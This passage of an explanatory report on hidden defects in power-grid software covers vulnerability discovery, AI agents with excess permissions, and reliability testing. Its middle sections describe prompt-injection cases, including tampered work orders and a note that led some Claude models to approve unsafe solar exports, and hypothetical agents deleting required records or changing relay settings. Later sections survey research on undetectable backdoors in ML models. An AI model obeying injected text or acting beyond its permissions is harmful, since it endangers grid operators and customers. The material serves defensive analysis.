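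Each step in analyzing a device's firmware can fail. Manufacturers may encrypt the firmware, which prevents analysts from unpacking it without the key. When programmers compile code, they usually discard the names that would identify its parts, and a manufacturer may have changed a library so much that it no longer matches the original. The Energy Department acknowledges that software bills of materials (SBOMs) and the tools that identify software components often have problems with accuracy and usability. Analysts may also find a faulty function but be unable to tell whether the device ever uses it.

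Laboratory testing can answer some of these questions because researchers can examine the equipment directly. The largest US effort for energy equipment is CyTRICS (Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems), which the Department of Energy funds and six national laboratories carry out. The department says the programme first ranks products by factors such as how common they are and how much a failure would affect operations. Researchers then list each chosen product's hardware, software and firmware components, test it for vulnerabilities, and report their findings to the manufacturer. They can also recommend ways to reduce the risk while utilities wait for a patch.

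These tests have found serious problems. In November 2022, CyTRICS listed vulnerabilities it had reported to General Electric, including one with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The laboratories have also tested a product from Hitachi Energy. Schneider Electric, Rockwell Automation and Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories are partners too. Because a few large manufacturers supply much of the grid's equipment, testing one product can benefit many utilities.

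But the programme can't test everything. The Department of Energy's *Energy Cyber Sense Program* describes the wider scheme that includes CyTRICS as voluntary, so a manufacturer with weak security can stay out. Each test also applies to one version of a product in particular configurations. The next firmware update may add a new library, and a utility may turn on a function that the laboratory left off. Expert testing is slow, so low-ranked products have to wait, and a rarely used device that is vital to one small utility could wait a long time.

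### AI-driven discovery

AI models can search much more code than human experts can. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Within a month, the initial group of about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they or Anthropic considered high or critical in severity. Power Magazine reports that one flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software code that automated tools had tested five million times.

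Anthropic also used the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The model searches each project's code and lists possible flaws. For many of these, an outside security firm tries to reproduce the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Maintainers can also ask for the findings without this check. The maintainers then develop and release a fix, and every manufacturer that uses the code has to adopt the new version.

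By 2 November 2026, the model and others from the company had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, according to Anthropic (2026). Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. A mailing list post hosted by Openwall (2026) preserves the figures from May, so readers can see how reporting and patching have changed since then.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
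| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of unpatched flaws tripled even though the share of flaws patched doubled. Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. The real gap is probably somewhat smaller. Of the reports up to November, 3,225 went to maintainers without an independent check and may include false alarms, and Anthropic doesn't always learn of a patch if the maintainers release it quietly. Many reports were also recent. Still, by May some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

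The 94.2% figure includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is hard to reach. The model also tends to overrate severity. Of 1,752 findings it had rated high or critical by May, reviewers judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be that serious. VulnCheck, a security company, describes a batch of five findings that contained three false alarms, one bug with no effect on security and one confirmed vulnerability. Five findings are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that a project's own maintainers may judge a report more strictly than an outside reviewer.

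Security expert Bruce Schneier objected in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) calls this a big problem. Anthropic's public ledger partly addresses the objection. It lists a hash for each finding, which is a short code calculated from the details. Once the details are published, outsiders can use the hash to check that the company didn't change its account, but they can't judge the finding until then.

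The main limitation for power grids is that the published figures on what the models have examined cover open-source code, while much of the software in relays and control centres belongs to manufacturers. Manufacturers benefit directly when the flaw is in a library they use. One published finding was in an open-source implementation of OPC UA, a standard that industrial equipment uses to exchange data. Another was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, and could have let an attacker forge certificates. The wolfSSL maintainers have fixed the flaw, but a device keeps it until the manufacturer includes the new version and the owner installs it.

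Companies that make control equipment had little part in the first round of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) cites a person familiar with the discussions, who said those choosing the participants hadn't been thinking about operational technology. The project later expanded to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* lists power and water among their industries.

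The Energy Department is using AI for similar work. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (November 2026) reported that officials said AI was helping them find grid vulnerabilities and model how critical systems depend on one another. The modelling could help estimate how much damage a flaw in a particular device would do, which a code search can't show. Its accuracy depends on the underlying records, though, and Southern Company's experience suggests that those records are often missing.

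### Whether faster discovery helps defenders or attackers

Defenders gain most where they control the code and can update it quickly. Anthropic reports that business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own software. According to Power Magazine, Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman was sceptical at first but has since said that some AI-written patches are good. A relay manufacturer could use these tools to find and fix firmware flaws before it sells a device, when corrections cost little and don't require shutting down a power line.

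Equipment already in service is a harder case. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that is sooner. In the earlier example, maintainers release a patch on day 14, researchers publish the flaw on day 59 and the relay gets its update on day 286. For the 227 days between publication and the update, anyone can read about a flaw that the relay still has. Skilled attackers may not need to wait for publication, because they can compare the patched library with the old one and see what changed.

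Attackers can also search for flaws, and they have no reason to report what they find. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* argues that newer AI models have sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are approaching closed models in ability. If so, restricting access to the best models gives defenders only a temporary lead.

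Tests by the security company Frenos suggest that in industrial systems this lead was still considerable in October 2026. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos gave ten AI models information about possible targets and asked them to plan attacks. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. The best open-weight model succeeded in 36.2%, and the best American open-weight model in only 5.2%. The tests measured planning, not the ability to find a new flaw or attack a working grid. Frenos sells protection against such attacks, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the company didn't name the models. Its setup was fairly simple, and better tools might have raised the scores.

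Finding an old flaw before an attacker does is still useful, because the utility can at least isolate the device until an outage allows a repair. But this helps only if the warning reaches the utility. According to S&P Global, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a central channel for operators of critical infrastructure, the US government and AI companies to work on patching flaws before anyone exploits them. CISA would be an obvious agency to coordinate this work, but Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported in April that the administration had cut the agency's funding and staff.

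## AI agents with too many permissions

An AI agent can cause problems on a power grid even when its training data, model and software libraries are sound. It can do anything its tools and accounts allow, whereas a forecasting model can at worst produce a bad forecast. Any permissions beyond those the agent's task requires are a latent defect.

### How a grid agent works

Language models are unreliable at calculating power flows, so developers connect them to programs that do it well. The model receives a task in ordinary language, along with a list of tools and the inputs each one requires. It replies with a structured request to run a tool. Conventional software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. These steps repeat until the model gives an answer or requests an action.

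*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes an early prototype agent from Argonne National Laboratory that only analyses and advises. If a user asks it to raise demand at one point of a test grid to 50 megawatts, the agent looks up the state of the simulated network, changes the demand and runs a solver that finds the cheapest workable generator schedule. It then checks that the solver succeeded and that power in matches power out, and reports the result. Every number in the report has to come from a tool's stored output, so that the model can't invent one. All six language models tested solved a 118-bus test case every time.

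*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) also chooses corrective actions, dividing the work among five agents. The first lists the voltages and line flows that are outside their limits, the second plans a remedy using switching, batteries and cuts in demand, and the third applies the plan to a copy of the network. The fourth reruns the power-flow calculation and undoes the changes if they didn't help, and the fifth writes a summary. The system fixed every scenario with four of the six language models tested, but 63% and 44% of them with the two smallest. The largest test network had 69 buses, and the researchers describe their work as an exploration, not a finished product.

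PowerAgent is an open-source project that combines standard workflows, connectors to engineering software and models trained on power-system data. *A Roadmap Towards Agentic Intelligence in Power Systems* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) presented it to the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, as a way to speed up work while engineers stay in control. Its connectors, called PowerMCP, let a language model run programs such as PowerWorld, OpenDSS and PSS/E. These programs simulate grids, so an agent connected to them can't open a real breaker. But the connectors follow a general standard, the Model Context Protocol, which a developer could also use to connect an agent to live equipment.

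### Reading, recommending, changing settings and operating

The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) sorts one example agent's tools into queries, simulation, diagnosis, grid actions and memory. To judge the risk, a utility also needs to know what lasting effect each permission can have.

| Permission | Example | What a mistake can do | When the harm appears |
|---|---|---|---|
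| Read | Query archived measurements | Expose confidential data | Possibly never |
| Recommend | Draft a switching plan | Mislead the person who approves it | When somebody checks the plan or carries it out |
| Change settings | Alter the current at which a relay trips | Leave a line poorly protected, or disconnect a healthy one | At the next fault or heavy load, perhaps months later |
| Operate equipment | Open a breaker | Cut off customers or overload other lines | Usually within seconds |

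Of the permissions an AI agent might hold, operating equipment has the most immediate effect, but a wrong setting can be harder to detect. SCADA shows an open breaker almost at once, while a badly set relay looks normal until a fault occurs, as with the hidden failures that Phadke and Thorp studied. Read access is also risky, because an intruder who learns the grid model can use it to design false measurements that pass the bad-data test.

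An agent that saves a false note during one task may act on it in a later one. Permission to write to its own memory can therefore affect how the agent uses all its other permissions, which makes this permission hard to classify in the table.

### Why excess permission is a latent defect

Engineers can freeze a conventional solver or a trained controller, test it thoroughly and install that exact version. *A-CPES* (2026), a proposed framework for agents in energy systems, explains that this doesn't work for an agent because the agent's behaviour depends on what it has read, what it remembers, which tools it has and which other agents it has delegated work to. A utility can't test every combination in advance, but it can decide which actions the agent is able to take.

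An agent that works properly uses only the permissions its task needs, so it behaves the same in an acceptance test whether it has no extra permissions or could open every breaker in the region. The extra permissions matter only when an error, a misleading document or a stolen credential leads to their use.

Errors in choosing tools are common enough to plan for. *Grid-Mind* (2026), which describes a different system from Argonne's GridMind, reports that an agent for studying new grid connections chose the right tools 84% of the time in 50 scenarios. Its tools run simulations, so a wrong choice mostly wastes time. A much lower error rate could still be serious for an agent that can change equipment settings. Suppose an agent carries out 100 tasks a day and mistakenly calls a settings tool once in 10,000 tasks. It would make three or four unwanted changes a year, and removing its access to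 that tool would prevent them.

An intruder who steals an agent's password or access key can use its account directly, without going through the model, so a more careful model would not prevent this.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, calls this problem "excessive agency". *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) links it to two older weaknesses, unauthorised action and privilege escalation, in which a user or program gains more authority than it should have. Utilities have long restricted what employees' accounts can do, so they already have many of the tools they need to deal with excessive agency.

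### A maintenance assistant with an engineering account

Suppose a utility wants an AI assistant to search its measurement archive each week and list the transformers and breakers that crews should inspect. To save time, someone gives it a protection engineer's existing account, which can also change the settings of 200 relays at 20 substations.

One of those relays disconnects its line when the current exceeds 1,200 amperes. The line usually carries 600 amperes and reaches 900 on the coldest evenings, and the weakest short circuit on it would draw 3,000. If the assistant lowers the setting to 800, the relay will disconnect a healthy line on a cold evening. If it raises the setting to 4,000, the relay won't respond to the weakest short circuit, and a backup relay farther away will have to clear the fault, probably disconnecting more customers. Neither change has any visible effect on an ordinary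 day.

The assistant could wrongly change a relay's settings without any attack. For example, after a crew replaces an instrument transformer, the archive and a relay might show different values for the same current. The correct repair might be to update a ratio in the archive, but an assistant that can write to the relay might change the relay instead. It might also follow an altered equipment bulletin that recommends a new setting. An intruder with the account's password could change all 200 relays directly.

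| Extra permission | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Read relay settings | An intruder learns which faults each relay will miss |
| Change relay settings | Relays trip healthy lines or fail to clear faults |
| Connect to relays over the network | An intruder can reach flaws in the relays' own software |
| Write to the archive | False records become training data for other models |
| Access all 20 substations when the task concerns three | One mistake can affect every site |
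| Use a password that never expires | A thief can return months later |

The assistant needs permission only to read the relevant measurements, preferably in a copy of the archive outside OT, and to add draft entries to one maintenance list that a person reviews. It doesn't need access to relays. If it later needs relay settings to interpret a measurement, an engineer can export them to a file.

With these permissions, an attempt to change a relay fails. A misleading document can still lead the assistant to produce a bad inspection list, and someone who steals access to the account can read measurements or add false drafts. A crew might then visit the wrong transformer while another one fails, so the utility still has to check the assistant's advice. The limits will also occasionally stop the assistant from doing something useful.

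### When an agent reads a misleading document

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it consults as one stream of text. In prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction into something the model will read, hoping the model will follow it. Singh and colleagues compare this to an older weakness called the confused deputy, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has authority into acting for them.

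In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) gives the example of an agent that receives a tampered work order with instructions to clear a diagnostic code by opening a heavily loaded line. The resulting command has the right format and comes from an authorised account, but it could overload other lines or cut off part of the network. Rafy's design therefore gives the agent no credentials for the equipment, and a separate program checks the physical effect of each command before releasing it.

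*Agreement Is Not Assurance* tested how such text affects three of Anthropic's Claude models. On a simulated 123-bus network, the agents decided whether groups of solar plants could safely export more power. False data from the plants made 29 unsafe requests look safe, but the agents could also read independent customer meters. Without misleading text, none of their decisions on these requests pushed voltages outside the limits. The researcher then added a note that appeared to come from a company that manages solar plants and said no verification was needed. Haiku 5.5 approved two of the 29 requests in full without reading a meter. Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading twelve meters, but none at the point where the predicted voltage rise was largest. Opus 5.5 approved none.

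Only three of the 87 decisions were bad approvals, and all the models came from one company. Still, the result shows a limit of narrow permissions, because the agents' task was to approve requests and they couldn't have done it without permission to approve them. A check outside the agent blocked the violations that the note caused.

An assistant that can only read and recommend can also contribute to harm. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an operator accepts unsafe advice because somebody has tampered with one of the assistant's sources, which include manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout, vendor advisories and internal procedures. They add that the operator's action might alter protection settings or assumptions about generation, putting stress on neighbouring systems. Other tools might then reuse the same false information and delay recovery.

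The case suggests that a utility should control who can edit an agent's sources as well as what the agent can do. If 300 employees and contractors can edit incident tickets, any of them can influence the assistant's advice. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which combines narrow permissions with isolation, human approval and a way to undo changes.

### How developers test grid agents

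Before giving an agent more authority, a utility would want to know how often it is right. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) notes that the number of grid agents has grown without an agreed way to evaluate them. Several groups published tests for these agents in 2026.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find the most dangerous pairs of line or transformer failures on a 39-bus test grid. The grid has 46 lines and transformers that can fail, which gives 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 pairs. Each agent could check only 80 pairs in detail before reporting the 20 it considered worst. The table shows the share of the true worst 20 that each method reported with supporting evidence, averaged over eight versions of the grid.

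| Method | Share of the worst 20 found |
|---|---|
| Ranking pairs by how heavily loaded they are | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R-35B | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1% |

The simple ranking did best, even though the language models could have called it as a tool. GPT-5.5's results varied widely between versions of the grid. Command-R checked about 13% of the worst cases but submitted a report in only one of the eight runs. None of the language models used the tool they had for adjusting generation to reduce overloads. The test uses a simplified power-flow calculation that ignores voltage, so its scores are a rough guide to how an agent would perform on a real grid.

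Agents did much better on a narrower task in *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026). A computer model of a solar plant failed all eight quality tests because its controls reacted too strongly. Agents had five attempts to repair it by changing only four control values. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten runs, and Haiku 4.5 in nine.

An agent got no credit for changing anything else, because an engineer couldn't accept an unauthorised edit even if it made the model pass. The test software also enforced this restriction, so the scores show that agents can work well within narrow permissions, but not that they would stay within those limits if their accounts allowed more.

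In a second task, agents had to pick the three most dangerous of ten short circuits, simulate them and evaluate possible remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed it in every run, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in 90% of runs, Haiku 4.5 in 70%, and a small Qwen model in none. Most failures came from trouble operating the simulator rather than from misjudging the faults.

In *PowerBench* (2026), agents did reasonably well on questions about a single device but struggled with questions about several. They often failed after retrieving the right evidence, so giving them access to more data wouldn't necessarily have helped.

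The test grids are also small. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (2026) puts the largest in published research at roughly 100 to 200 buses, compared with about 10,000 for a large transmission operator.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduced Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents in power systems and operational technology. Stormbreaker builds on Mjölnir, the AI model testbed the department announced in April. It supports two kinds of test. One changes a single part of the setup, such as the instructions or tools, and measures the effect. The other makes a task steadily harder until the agent fails. A utility could use the first kind to measure the effect of excess permissions directly, by testing the same agent with narrow and broad sets of tools. The announcement gives no scores.

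### Auditing what an agent can do

A permission audit compares the actions an agent can take with those its task requires. Reading the account settings isn't enough, because an agent blocked from doing something one way may be able to do it another way.

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. It lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's working folder or reading a file of passwords. For each of 13 configurations, it identifies which outcomes were possible and who had to take part in each one.

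OpenCode and Gemini CLI both have a planning mode called "Plan". OpenCode's planning mode restricts the agent's ordinary file-editing tool, but the agent can still run system commands, which can also edit files, so 537 outcomes were possible in both the planning mode and the normal one. Gemini CLI's planning mode removed access to system commands, and the number of possible outcomes fell from 552 to 76.

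In Codex, the two modes differed mainly in whether the agent needed someone else's agreement. When it had to ask for approval, it could achieve only 318 of the 597 possible outcomes (53%) alone. With full access, it could achieve all 599 alone. An audit that counted only possible outcomes would have found almost no difference between the modes.

The study tested coding agents and measured what they could do, not how likely they were to do it. The method would still suit a utility. For the maintenance assistant, auditors could list outcomes such as a change to a relay setting or an archive record. They would then look for every route to each outcome, including system commands, other agents and shared passwords, and try those routes on a laboratory copy of the equipment.

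Auditors should also check any agents that the main agent can start or delegate to. *AuthorityLens* found that these agents often had the same authority as the agent that created them. Adding a second agent as a reviewer improves safety only if the first agent can't act without the reviewer's approval.

### Separate identities and unapproved tools

An agent that works through an engineer's account leaves records under that engineer's name, so investigators may not be able to tell whether the engineer, the agent or an intruder changed a relay setting. An agent with its own account can have narrower permissions than any employee, and staff can switch it off without locking anyone out. A separate account with the same broad permissions would make the records clearer but wouldn't reduce the harm an error could do.

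Separate accounts don't help with tools the utility doesn't know about. Thapa and colleagues define "shadow AI" as unapproved or undocumented use of AI at work, such as asking a public chatbot to troubleshoot equipment or analyse an incident. *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, an article on the trade site Manufacturing.net, warns that an agent on an engineer's laptop can use any system the engineer is logged in to.

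The article gives two hypothetical examples that involve no attacker. In one, an engineer asks an agent to make a laptop run faster, and the agent deletes old files from a shared drive, including production records the company has to keep. In the other, a technician can't connect to a remote system after an update. She follows an agent's advice to remove the update, which restores the connection but also brings back a serious security flaw.

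Banning unapproved tools probably won't stop every employee from trying one. A utility can limit the damage by giving each engineer an everyday account that can't change equipment and a second account used only for making those changes. The article similarly recommends giving each user the least access the job requires and separating networks into zones. These measures also protect against human mistakes and stolen passwords, so they are worthwhile even if nobody at the utility uses an unapproved agent.

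### Agents in real control rooms

There is little public evidence about AI agents in working control rooms. Rafy's comparison of published systems lists GridMind, Grid-Agent and PowerAgent as able to execute actions, but the published tests of GridMind and Grid-Agent changed only simulated networks. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* cites a September 2026 project in which an agent works with a digital copy of a transmission control room. Software restricts the agent to approved tools and a set number of steps, and the model can't bypass the operator's approval.

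The CAISO pilot is closer to live operations but only gives advice. The Manufacturing.net article says most industrial plants haven't formally deployed agents in OT, though it gives no figures.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public account of a language-model agent changing relay settings or operating breakers at a working utility. There may be private trials or unapproved use. If a utility's agents share accounts with its engineers, the utility might not be able to tell from its records whether an agent or an engineer took an action.

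## Why tests, alarms and operators miss these defects

On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread across parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. Nearly two hours before it began, an alarm program in an Ohio control room had stopped working, and the operators didn't realise for more than an hour. The program contained no AI and nobody had tampered with it, but years of testing and use had not revealed its flaw. Investigators recorded in detail how the people and systems around the program did not detect the failure.

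### The alarm program that stopped in 2003

The control room belonged to the utility FirstEnergy and used a GE energy management system, which combined SCADA with alarms and other tools for operators. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) says the system entered service in 1995 and had its last major update in 1998. The alarm program had failed before, but never in this way.

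| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives. The program then stalls, and unprocessed data builds up behind it |
| 14:27 | A major line trips and reconnects. FirstEnergy gets no alarm |
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring utility, phones about the line. The operator dismisses the information |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and a backup takes over the alarm program in its stalled state |
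| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree, trips and stays out of service |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server. Its diagnostics show every expected process running, but the alarm program is still frozen |
| 15:32, 15:41 | Two more major lines trip after touching trees |
| 15:42 | A control room operator tells the IT staff about the alarm problem for the first time |
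| 16:05 | A fourth major line trips, and within minutes the failures spread across the region |

The backup server didn't help because it took over the program in its stalled state. The restart also appeared to succeed because the diagnostics checked only that the programs were running, not that alarms were reaching the operators. By 15:42 the operators considered the grid too precarious for a full restart, which would have left them with even fewer tools while it ran.

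GE's engineers took about eight weeks to find the flaw, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). They went through roughly a million lines of code and reproduced the failure in a laboratory by adding delays to the program while feeding it alarms. The cause was a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes act with a particular timing. A coding mistake let two processes write to the same data at once, during a window of only milliseconds. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* explains that such failures are hard to reproduce because they depend on conditions that are hard to observe, such as the activity of other programs on the same computer.

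Accounts differ on how much of the blackout to attribute to the software. GE Energy (2004) objected to those that blamed its product, pointing out that operators could still get accurate information at monitoring points. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) also rejected "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and traced the causes to the decisions of people and organisations, such as FirstEnergy letting trees grow too close to its lines. These objections are fair, but the flaw still mattered, because operators with working alarms would have had about an hour to relieve the other lines after the first one failed.

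### What years without a failure can prove

GE's Mike Unum told The Register that the system had run for more than three million hours at customers' sites without the flaw appearing. He doubted that more testing would have found it. We can calculate how much reassurance such a record gives.

Suppose a program fails at an average rate of λ (lambda) failures per hour. The chance of no failure in N hours is e^(−λN). The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that would give such a record only 5% of the time:

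e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / N ≈ 3/N

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. For three million hours without a failure, the rule gives an upper limit of one failure per million hours. More than 100 utilities used GE's system. A hundred copies running all year accumulate 876,000 hours, so the record was consistent with almost one failure a year among them.

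Stricter requirements quickly become impossible to test. To show that a program fails less than once in 100 million hours, those hundred utilities would need to run it for about 340 years without a failure. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that the reliability people require of critical software is often near or beyond what anyone can demonstrate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly prove extremely high reliability.

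The 3/N rule also holds only if future conditions resemble those in the test. Three million hours of testing in mild weather provide little evidence of how a program will behave in an ice storm. Running a hundred copies of a model on the same recorded data does not provide a hundred times the evidence, because every copy encounters the same conditions.

A utility that tests a forecasting model on a year of past data may miss defects that appear only under rare conditions. A year contains 35,040 intervals of 15 minutes. If a condition has probability q of occurring in each interval, the probability that it occurs at least once in the year is 1 − (1 − q)^35,040.

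| Chance per 15-minute interval | Chance of appearing in a year of data | Data needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 10 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30% | 9 years |
| 1 in a million | 3.4% | 85 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.35% | 855 years |

A condition with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in any interval would probably not appear in any test a utility could run on its own records. But if 1,000 utilities used the same model, it would occur about 35 times a year among them. The table treats each interval as independent, but real weather carries over from one interval to the next. A rare cold spell may last for hundreds of intervals and then not return for a decade, so a single year of data often contains either none of it or a lot.

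These figures apply to accidental flaws. No amount of historical data will contain a planted trigger that never occurs naturally. Testing every possible input isn't practical either. If a model reads 24 hourly temperatures and each can take 50 values, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁰ combinations. A computer testing a million per second would need more than 10²⁷ years. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) add in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that a model's weaknesses come from a complex interaction between its training data and the training algorithm, which makes it hard to predict which inputs are worth testing.

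Better design can prevent some flaws that tests are unlikely to find. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI International told The Register that makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on building reliable software. Programmers have standard ways, for example, to stop two processes from writing to the same data at once, but they have no equally dependable way to build a neural network.

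### Backdoors that no test can find

Two anomaly detectors did little better than guessing against GridTroj. That result doesn't rule out a better detector, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors would defeat better detectors too. In their scenario, a customer pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any input to change the model's answer.

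Their broadest result covers any classifier, if the customer can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The proof links the backdoor to a digital signature, which others can check but can't forge without a secret key. Without that key, no efficient algorithm (one whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows) can find even one input where the original and backdoored models give different answers. The two models therefore have practically the same accuracy, however many tests the customer runs. Even a customer who has seen some altered inputs can't use them to make a new one.

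The guarantee doesn't apply if the customer can examine the model's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for that case, but it covers only a few simple designs, including networks with a single hidden layer. Here the dishonest company uses the correct data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting model from one trained honestly, even with all the weights and training data.

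Both results depend on the assumption that certain mathematical problems have no fast solution. Cryptographers widely believe this, and modern encryption depends on similar assumptions, but nobody has proved it. The results don't mean that every backdoor is undetectable, or that anyone has hidden one of this kind in grid software. They apply more directly to a fault detector, which chooses between categories, than to a demand forecast.

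The single-layer result has another weakness. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that in one of the 2022 designs, a person without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs that work better than the key holder's. An attacker would then gain little by planting the backdoor.

Their own proof covers deep networks and shows that the key holder has a large advantage. The honest and backdoored models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help a tester tell them apart. The proof requires the network's first layer to be random, stay fixed during training and compress the input heavily. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor makes two different inputs produce nearly the same output,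 which an attacker could use to make something dangerous look harmless.

Researchers have also tried to extend these results to models in everyday use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof for standard image classifiers, but the proof compares the backdoored model with a version of the original that has random noise added to its weights. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that this is a strong assumption, because normal training doesn't produce weights with added noise. They conjecture, but do not prove, that their own backdoor is undetectable. It is therefore still uncertain how well a backdoor can withstand inspection of the weights in the kinds of model a utility is likely to buy.

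Backdoors planted by poisoning training labels are harder to hide. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) points out that a model can respond to a trigger only if it has learned to recognise it. If the model learned this from the labels in its training data, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule that defines the trigger. In experiments on four language models, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

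However, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and a utility that has never had an incident won't have any. Kaneko's proof covers reconstructing a backdoor's trigger rule, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor. It also does not cover attackers who alter the weights directly or craft the training inputs around a secret.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

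If some backdoors are undetectable, a defender may do better to treat every model as if it had one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

One of their methods works when the true relationship between inputs and outputs is close to a straight line. Suppose a town's winter demand is 1,000 megawatts at 0°C and falls by 20 megawatts for each degree of warming. At −5°C the correct forecast is 1,100 megawatts, but a backdoored model gives 800. The defender queries the model at two random temperatures instead of −5°C, say 2°C and 8°C, and gets 960 and 840. Extending the line through these points to −5°C gives 1,100. The defender repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median, which protects against the occasional pair that includes a bad answer.

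The method works because the attacker can corrupt only a small share of the model's answers without ruining its measured accuracy. A random question is therefore likely to get an uncorrupted answer, even if the attacker's target question does not. The defender does not need access to the model's weights.

This method loses some accuracy. If the model's answer at 2°C were 5 megawatts too high, the extrapolated forecast would be about 11 megawatts too high. In the basic method, the possible error grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, so a model with hundreds of inputs would have to be extremely accurate to begin with. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this growth in a second version, which assumes that the noise in the real data isn't malicious.

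A utility can check a model's accuracy with a modest random sample, but it generally can't verify the assumption about the shape of the data. The proofs cover relationships close to a straight line, a polynomial or certain other simple functions. Electricity demand rises in both cold and hot weather, so a straight line fits it only over part of the year. The research shows that a hidden defect can in principle be removed without being detected, but it doesn't yet give utilities a tool for large forecasting models.

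The 2022 paper describes the limits of simpler remedies. Further training can fail to remove its signature-based backdoors. Adding random noise to the inputs can disrupt a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it.

### What monitoring systems check

A defect that every test missed before installation might still show up in use, but each of a utility's monitoring systems is designed to detect a particular kind of problem. The task force distinguishes status alarms, which report that a device such as a breaker has changed position, from limit alarms, which report that a measurement such as voltage is too high or too low. Network monitoring tools are designed to detect unusual traffic between computers.

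Suppose a model forecasts demand of 940 megawatts for tomorrow evening, actual demand will be 1,000, and demand on past winter evenings has ranged from 850 to 1,150.

| Check | What it examines | Why the forecast passes |
|---|---|---|
| Status alarm | Positions of breakers and switches | No device has changed position |
| Limit alarm | Present voltages, currents and flows | They are all normal today |
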